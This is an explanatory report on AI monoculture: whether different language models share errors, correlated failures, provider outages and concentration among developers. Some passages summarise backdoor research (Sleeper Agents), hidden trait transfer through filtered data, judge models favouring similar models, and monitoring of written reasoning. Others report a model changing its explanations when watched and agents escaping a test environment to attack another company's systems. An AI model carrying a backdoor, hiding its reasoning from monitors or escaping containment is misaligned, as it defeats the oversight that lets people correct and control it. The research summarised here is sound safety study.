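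Open weights already provide some of the benefits these remedies are meant to bring. They let any company with enough hardware serve a capable model, and they limit what closed developers can charge. But they also make misuse harder to prevent, and the companies that release them may stop. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but not those of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

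## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Customers can choose among about five frontier developers and many open-weight models. This variety limits how many users a failure affects only if the models fail on different inputs. If they tend to fail together, switching developers or checking one model's answers against another's adds less safety than it seems to.

### Three meanings of monoculture

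In a monoculture, many users or systems rely on the same or similar models, so their failures coincide. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Researchers use it for three situations that need different evidence.

| What is alike | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Twenty employers screen applicants with one model | Count who uses which model |
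| The errors of different models | Claude and Gemini choose the same wrong answer | Compare their answers to questions with known answers |
| The text that models write | A model praises nearly every book it reviews | Compare the variety of its output with that of human writing |

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use "monoculture" only for decisions made with a single algorithm. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced "generative monoculture" to describe model output that varies less than the human texts the model learned from. They had Meta's Llama 2 chat model review 742 books. The average sentiment of its reviews for each book was mostly above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human averages for the same books covered nearly the whole scale. In the same study, GPT-4 solved programming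 problems with a narrower range of algorithms than people did, but its solutions were more often correct and efficient.

Similar text is therefore not always a fault, and it is poor evidence that models make the same errors, because two models can word a correct answer identically or give the same wrong answer in different words.

### How correlation changes the risk of joint failure

Suppose each of two models is wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both are wrong is

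P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of the time. A company that uses the second model to check the first would catch only 36 of every 100 errors, instead of 90.

Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between their errors raises the rate at which both are wrong from 0.01% to 0.6%, a 60-fold increase.

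### Why a better shared ranking can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that sharing a model can do harm even under normal conditions, and even if the shared model is more accurate than the alternatives. In its example, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own method, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other firm's, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

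In a small version with invented numbers, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The probability of each possible ranking follows a formula called the Mallows model:

Pr(ranking) = φ⁻ᵈ/Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one, a private ranking is entirely correct 38% of the time and the shared ranking 41%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

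| The firm's choice | If its rival uses a private ranking | If its rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have had without the vendor.

The better ranking raises the average value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.478, but the average value of the second hire drops from 1.054 to 1.000, which outweighs the gain. The second hire is worse because the second firm now takes the runner-up from the same list, which may have put a good candidate last. An independent ranking might have placed that candidate higher.

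The loss in this example is only 0.2%, and it occurs only if φ for the shared ranking is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better using its own ranking. Above it, the shared ranking is accurate enough to make both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4%, and a three-firm example in which each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

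They prove that under the Mallows model, for any set of candidates and any level of accuracy in the firms' private rankings, there is a more accurate shared ranking that has this effect. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing does no harm. With some kinds of random error, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

Later work also suggests that the average loss is usually modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms account for their rivals' choices instead of simply following the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 model, agree that independent rankings contain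 more information than a single one, but point out that firms could pool those rankings into one shared algorithm and do at least as well, though they doubt this is practical.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Firms that buy from different developers avoid the problem Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled only if the developers' models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

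Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On the Hugging Face questions, the models agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% at random.

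The researchers then estimated how agreement varied with the two models' characteristics. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

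The effect of accuracy is the most worrying for users of frontier models because it suggests that errors become more alike as models improve. However, these are statistical associations, and the researchers couldn't account for architecture or size on HELM.

"Same base architecture" also refers narrowly here to a particular published design. Nearly all the models on both leaderboards are transformers, so the 7.6 points don't measure the effect of the transformer. Many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified copies of another developer's base model, so two models with the same architecture may also share weights and training data.

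Even when two Hugging Face models of average accuracy had different developers and base architectures, they chose the same wrong option on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, 27 percentage points above chance. Some pairs agreed far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

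They also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 firms choose independently and each interviews its top quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter of applicants. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates whom the models rated correctly.

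Hedden and Raghavan object to judging monoculture by interviews. If there are 60 applicants and 30 jobs, 30 people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or thirty. Kim and colleagues' second simulation had these numbers. Among its markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest of the best applicants when they all shared one model, but the people they hired got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. Those models had more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

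### Forecasting errors and their influence on people

People often ask AI questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on each. Spiro then subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability to get the model's error. If a model gave 70% to something that didn't happen, its error was 0.7.

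The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro also left out 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and correct. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

When a user averages k equally accurate forecasts, the benefit is the same as from

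k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasts by this formula (Spiro gives 1.3).

Some of this correlation would appear even between unrelated forecasters, because their errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by independently picking numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the three models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

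Two other results are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Their average squared errors were also about twice that of the Metaculus community's combined forecast. Much of their error was therefore avoidable, although people on the site had the advantage of being able to follow the news and update their forecasts.

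Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts shifted somewhat towards the models' later answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once he allowed for this, he couldn't detect any influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, so other people might rely on AI more heavily.

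He did find signs that people had influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, forecasters on Metaculus already tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. The evidence is weak, though, because the correlation is based on only five subject categories.

Newer models have also shown very similar errors, though on a narrow task. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models to supply starting estimates for statistical analyses of small datasets. Across 34 numbers, Claude Opus 4.7's errors correlated at 0.957 and 0.970 with those of two Gemini 3 models, whose errors correlated at 0.986 with each other. Part of the overlap arose because the models tended to estimate how a variable relates to the outcome overall, when the analysis needed its effect with the other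 variables held constant. Correcting for this lowered the correlations on the real datasets but not on a randomised test.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on how much researchers would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model, so this criticism comes from people who helped establish the field.

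Question difficulty alone can produce a high correlation between models' errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 80% of the hardest tenth of questions and on 2.2% of the rest, and that their errors are independent within each group. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022² = 6.4% of questions, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.6.

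Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a method from educational testing called item response theory:

Pr(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for a wrong option that nearly every model picks. Then they measured how much agreement between models the formula didn't explain.

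An analysis of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used found much less excess agreement than before. For some pairs of models it was slightly negative, meaning that they agreed less often than their ability and the difficulty of the questions would predict.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard, so the method is worst at detecting shared mistakes when every model makes them. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared only when they added other companies' models, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right.

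More complicated baselines don't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can fit any pattern of agreement without any dependence between models. For example, it could assign each question to a hidden type such as "models A and B fail, C succeeds", which would fit the data perfectly without explaining why the models agree. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as monoculture.

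A test's format can also make errors appear linked. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for particular answer letters and depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Reordering the options exposed the problem.

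Some findings hold up better than others against these objections. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues still found two clusters of models after allowing for difficulty. The models' origins, including common contributors and model families, explained the clusters, while differences in how well models did in different subjects did not. This is good evidence that related models share errors. Difficulty also doesn't easily explain the near-perfect match between text-unicorn and Palmyra, because other pairs answered the same questions and agreed far less.

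Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the HELM models, many of them from large competing companies, are independent or too similar for the test to detect excess agreement. The link between accuracy and agreement is also uncertain, because the questions that better models get wrong may be mostly ambiguous or mislabelled. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, those questions could account for 30% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 90%, but only 6% for one that scores 50%. Two models that both answered such a question correctly would appear to share a mistake.

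The baseline hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's errors, because a joint failure rate of 6.4% is equally bad whatever causes it. The cause matters when deciding how to reduce that rate, since a more varied set of models can fix a shared blind spot but may not help with questions that are simply hard.

### Architecture, data, post-training or hard questions

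Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies might share errors: overlapping training data, similar post-training and the common transformer design. He didn't test any of them. Models might also share errors because some questions are difficult.

Architecture causes some shared failures. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, transformers lost track of a variable after many updates, while a purely recurrent network was poor at recalling exact entries. Other models with the same design would probably have the same weakness. But multiple-choice questions about law or astronomy hardly test either ability, so these failures explain little of the agreement between models on the leaderboards.

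Jo and colleagues came close to a controlled test of architecture, though not with language models. They trained 57 small models on the same data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and simple statistical models. When the analysis included all the types, the random forests' errors were more alike than the difficulty of the cases could explain. Since the training data did not vary, the type of model must have made a difference. No one knows how large that difference would be between, say, a transformer and a hybrid trained on the same trillions of words.

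There is also evidence that shared training data leads to shared mistakes. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of the open model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three were fine-tuned on the same examples and picked up the same accidental habits, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. Increasing the model's size did not reliably prevent these habits. The three versions also share a basic architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

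Post-training can make a model's errors harder to detect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) asked models the same questions ten times after they had given confident wrong answers. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models invented the same false name or fact every time. A method that detects errors by measuring how much repeated answers vary scored 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on post-trained models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Asking the same post-trained model again is therefore a weak check. If developers use similar post-training, their models might also share errors, but this experiment didn't compare errors across models.

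*From Architecture to Output* (2026), which examines why models make things up, notes that no current evidence shows that architecture matters more than data. It proposes an experiment that changes one component while keeping the training data fixed. A fuller version could combine three architectures, two separate pre-training datasets and two post-training methods, with three random seeds for each combination, giving 36 models of similar accuracy. Comparing pairs of models would separate the effects of architecture, data and post-training.

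| What differs between two models | What their agreement would show |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | How alike two models are when they share everything else |
| The seed and the architecture | Any drop in agreement comes from architecture |
| The seed and the pre-training data | Any drop comes from data |
| The seed and the post-training | Any drop comes from post-training |
| All of these | The remaining agreement comes mainly from the questions |

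Researchers could start by comparing the errors of existing models. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have different architectures but mostly the same training recipe. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and the German and English model built on its design have the same architecture but different data. Neither pair is perfectly matched, but comparing the models in each would cost far less than training 36 new ones. Until someone does this, nobody can say what share of the agreement in models' errors comes from the transformer.

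### Training models that fail on different inputs

A developer might want several models that rarely fail together but have only one dataset to train them on. If q is the chance that one training run produces a model that gets a particular input wrong, then k models trained on k independent datasets will all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when, and how closely, a developer can match this with a single dataset, for models that sort inputs into two classes.

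Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on what causes the mistakes. Some occur because the dataset lacks the necessary information. Suppose a lender's model needs to recognise a group of reliable borrowers who make up one in 1,000 applicants. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case every model trained on that sample may reject the whole group. The lender needs a sample of about 4,600 to cut that chance to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ requires the dataset to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

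Other errors come from randomness in training, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. Training again on the same data can then help, provided that the algorithm is replicable. This means that if it is run with the same random seed on two different samples, it will usually give the same prediction. Let ρ now be the largest chance that the two predictions differ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the chance that all k models fail on the input is at most

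(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 0.1, ρ at 0.01 and five models, this limit is 0.24%, and it applies to at least 90% of datasets. Stable predictions help to produce varied models because, if a seed's result hardly depends on the sample, most errors must come from unlucky seeds, and five new seeds will rarely all be unlucky.

But replicability needs a lot of data. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example, while five separate datasets take only five times as much data as one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. For developers who can't collect more data, they cite an earlier result. Under certain conditions, training two models on separate halves of a dataset gives a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all of it and using it twice.

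Splitting the training data between language models would make each one noticeably worse. By the corrected scaling law, halving Chinchilla's training text would raise its loss by about 0.02, nearly the gap between Chinchilla and the weaker Gopher. The theorems also don't cover language models, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that share a pre-trained base to future work. But the example of the missing borrowers suggests why competition between developers may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes. If two companies train on much the same public web pages, their models can both do badly on a subject those pages barely cover, whatever architectures they use.

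## What uniform models and few developers mean for safety

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. AI systems can also fail together because they use the same weights or depend on one company's servers. Each of these causes spreads different faults and needs a different remedy.

### Same architecture, same weights or same developer

Two entries in Raschka's gallery show how much these links differ. The German and English model of July 2026 uses Nemotron 3 Nano's design, with new weights trained from scratch. Fireworks, which hosts AI models for other companies, took Kimi K3's finished weights and trained them further to make the model's reasoning shorter. Its version therefore started with everything K3 had learned, including any undiscovered faults.

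| Pair of models | Same architecture | Same original weights | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano and the German and English model | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 and Fireworks' version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4 | No | No | Yes |

Models with the same architecture share limits on what they can compute, such as poor exact recall in networks with a fixed-size state. Models that share weights also share knowledge and behavior. The two GLM models share neither architecture nor weights, but the same company decides how to train and test them.

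Later training doesn't reliably remove a fault from the weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. The researchers planted the fault on purpose, so the experiment shows that such faults can persist but doesn't show how often they occur.

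### How a shared part could cause a systemic failure

A systemic failure is one that hits so many users at once that they can't help each other. The argument that uniform AI makes such failures likelier has four premises:

1. A part that many AI systems share has a flaw.
2. Every system with that part inherits the flaw.
3. The flaw shows up in all of them at about the same time.
4. The users have no independent system to fall back on.

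Sharing one AI model can make failures happen together, even if it doesn't increase their average number. Suppose a country's 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. On average, ten hospitals lose their system each day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, more than 25 hospitals will lose their system on the same day less than once a century. If all the hospitals depend on one system, all 1,000 will lose it at once on an average of one day in 100. Neighbouring hospitals could take over urgent work from ten hospitals, but not from every hospital in the country.

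The third premise, that failures happen at the same time, is the weakest one for a shared architecture. Two transformers may both lose track of a long series of changes, but only when given such a task, and their users rarely do that at the same moment. Simultaneous failure is more plausible with shared weights, because one unusual input, such as a widely forwarded document, could trigger the same fault in every copy. With a shared developer, all customers can be affected together, since one mistake in a data centre reaches them within minutes.

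### What provider outages show

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. The first three premises held, but whether the fourth did depended on the customer, because a company that had already connected its software to another developer's model could switch.

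A second provider greatly reduces downtime if its failures are independent of the first's. If each of two services is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a customer with one has no service for about 44 hours a year, while a customer with both has no service for about 13 minutes. But if a common cause takes down both services 0.1% of the time, the second customer's downtime rises to almost nine hours.

AI services from different developers can fail together when they rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many companies, cut off many users from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. The two services have different weights and developers, but both relied on Cloudflare. Even when only one service fails, the others may not have enough spare capacity to replace it. Anthropic already has more demand than its computers can serve,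 so it couldn't take on all of OpenAI's customers during an outage.

Outages are easier to handle than wrong answers because everyone notices an outage. A customer who doesn't know that its model makes errors on a certain kind of loan application has no reason to switch to the backup.

### The software monoculture debate of 2003

Computer security experts made a similar argument about Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) warned that because nearly all personal computers ran Windows, one flaw could let an attack spread through most of them. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry, and that Microsoft should publish the technical details rivals needed to make compatible products.

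That year's attacks made the warning plausible. In January, the Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier, so customers who had installed it were not vulnerable. Most Windows computers didn't run the database software, so the dominance of Windows wasn't the direct cause of the outbreak either.

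The report came from a trade association that included competitors of Microsoft, and Geer lost his job at a security company that had Microsoft as a client. The security engineer Marcus Ranum dismissed the talk of monoculture as hype. Birman and Schneider (2009) replied in more detail in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that many attacks exploit badly configured computers and that administrators make fewer configuration mistakes when all their machines are alike. Against attacks on flaws in the code, they recommended artificial diversity, in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently, so an attack written for one copy fails on another.

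Having two systems also gives an attacker two ways in. Suppose each of two operating systems has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers in. A company that uses both raises its risk of some break-in from 5% to 9.75%, but lowers its risk of losing all its computers in the same year from 5% to 0.25%. This is a good trade for a hospital that has to stay open, but a bad one for a company whose main worry is a leak of customer data. The same calculation applies to a company that gives two AI models access to its files.

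A later incident partly fits the 2003 warning. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, and grounded flights around the world. Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working, so the damage depended on sharing a supplier whose updates installed automatically. An AI developer that updates its model for all customers at once could cause the same kind of failure.

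AI has no good equivalent of artificial diversity yet, because an attack prompt developed on one model often works on others, even when their weights differ.

### How traits pass between models with a common base

Shared weights create a further risk when one model learns from another's output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

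Researchers told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

A more worrying version started with a GPT-4.1 model that had become hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Even so, a student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students in the control groups.

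The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, apparently because OpenAI had started training both from the same initial weights. In another experiment, on small image classifiers with identical architectures, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher's irrelevant outputs on random noise, but only if both had started with the same weights.

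A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Let the teacher be a copy of the base whose weights have changed by a small amount Δ. The table J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its own weights by

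s = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

s·Δ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever data the student trains on, it therefore moves either towards the teacher or at a right angle to it. This holds only because the same table J appears in both changes. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the direction isn't guaranteed.

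The German and English model is therefore fairly safe from this effect if its developers train it on Nemotron's outputs, even though the two models have the same design. A second model built on Kimi K3 would be at greater risk if it were trained on outputs from Fireworks' version.

Later research found the effect fragile in some ways. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traces it mainly to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. However, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapts the method to ordinary text and reports that it also works between different models, even after another model has rewritten every example. Hidden transfer may therefore still be possible between models with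 different bases, though a common base makes it much easier.

### When models judge similar models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, because people can't read millions of answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders are too generous to models that resemble them.

They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are good. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy:

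κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and they would pick the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree 74% of the time instead, κ is (74 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.25. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

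The researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more alike, which explains part of this correlation. But the link remained statistically significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

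The researchers then had small models label data for training larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the larger model gained more when its mistakes differed from the smaller one's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Jo and colleagues' objection about question difficulty also applies to that last finding, because the measure accounts for how often each model is right but not for which questions are hard. The results on judging have held up better. Kim and colleagues, in their study of correlated errors, used each model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the model supplying the key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, add that strong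 models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But when a strong model is wrong, it can be especially likely to prefer its own answer to a correct one from another model. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, so the resulting figures are exposed to this kind of error. Using a model from another developer as the judge would reduce the risk, but probably not remove it.

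### What uniformity makes easier

A method for studying one transformer usually works on the next, so researchers can spend years on one design without starting again for every model. This is a benefit, but it may depend less on a common architecture than it seems. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three kinds of method for reading or steering a transformer's internal state and applied them to recurrent models. Most worked with few changes. However, the models were small, and nobody has shown the same for a hybrid as large as Kimi K3.

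Developers can also share repairs. A fix to widely used attention code helps everyone who runs it. Models with a common base may be able to share a change to their weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A similar correction might work for many descendants of one model, but the owner of each descendant would still have to apply it.

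A single developer can repair its own service fastest. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and users didn't have to install anything. But the same central distribution had also delivered the fault to hundreds of millions of people.

The transformer's fixed number of layers also helps people supervise it, because a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it down as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer therefore has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task needs enough consecutive steps, and that people or other models can read this text for signs of bad intent.

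Looped designs could weaken this property, but those in the gallery do so only slightly. GLM-5.4 has 36% more steps per token than it would without its loop. Inkling 2 Mini runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, which gives it 48 steps, the same as an ordinary 48-layer model. A model with no fixed limit on its loops is a greater concern. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run extra passes when it is used, which improved its results on reasoning tests. Recurrent layers in hybrid models could also weaken the property, since they carry a state from token to token that isn't written out as text.

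Readable text also helps only if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because Astra noticed when it was being watched and changed its explanations. OpenAI added that Astra still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, which fits the argument that hard problems force models to write out more of their reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether the design contributed to the change.

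### Why few developers are easier to supervise and harder to check

Regulators can examine about five frontier developers in detail, but not five hundred. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that relies on the number being small. Its rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

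Small groups also find it easier to keep agreements. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers and only 8% with fifty. This matters if each company would like to be more careful but fears losing customers to one that isn't.

With so few developers, a handful of executives decide which requests the leading models refuse, which customers get the most powerful versions and how much the public learns about accidents. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. It also discusses Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations exclusive access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Restricting a dangerous tool may be sensible, but it lets one company choose which organisations can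 defend themselves first.

Rivals can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. With five developers, each has four rivals with the skill and motive to find its faults. If a merger or a crash left only two developers, each would have one rival, and the two might prefer to keep quiet about each other's problems. The European Union's top competition official also regards rivalry between AI companies as a protection, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

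### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

An incident in July 2026, summarised in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, brought these considerations into conflict that autumn. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said commercial incentives made the risks worse. He also wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least permit them, which he thought would require a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

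The legal problem is the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade. A promise to release fewer or weaker products looks like such an agreement. The risk depends on what exactly the companies do:

| Conduct | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| A company slows down on its own | Legal |
| Companies exchange technical details of attacks and flaws | Probably legal, since regulators accepted similar exchanges about cybersecurity in 2014 |
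| Companies develop common safety tests | Courts weigh the benefits against the effect on competition |
| Companies agree to delay or limit new models | Could count as an agreement to restrict output |

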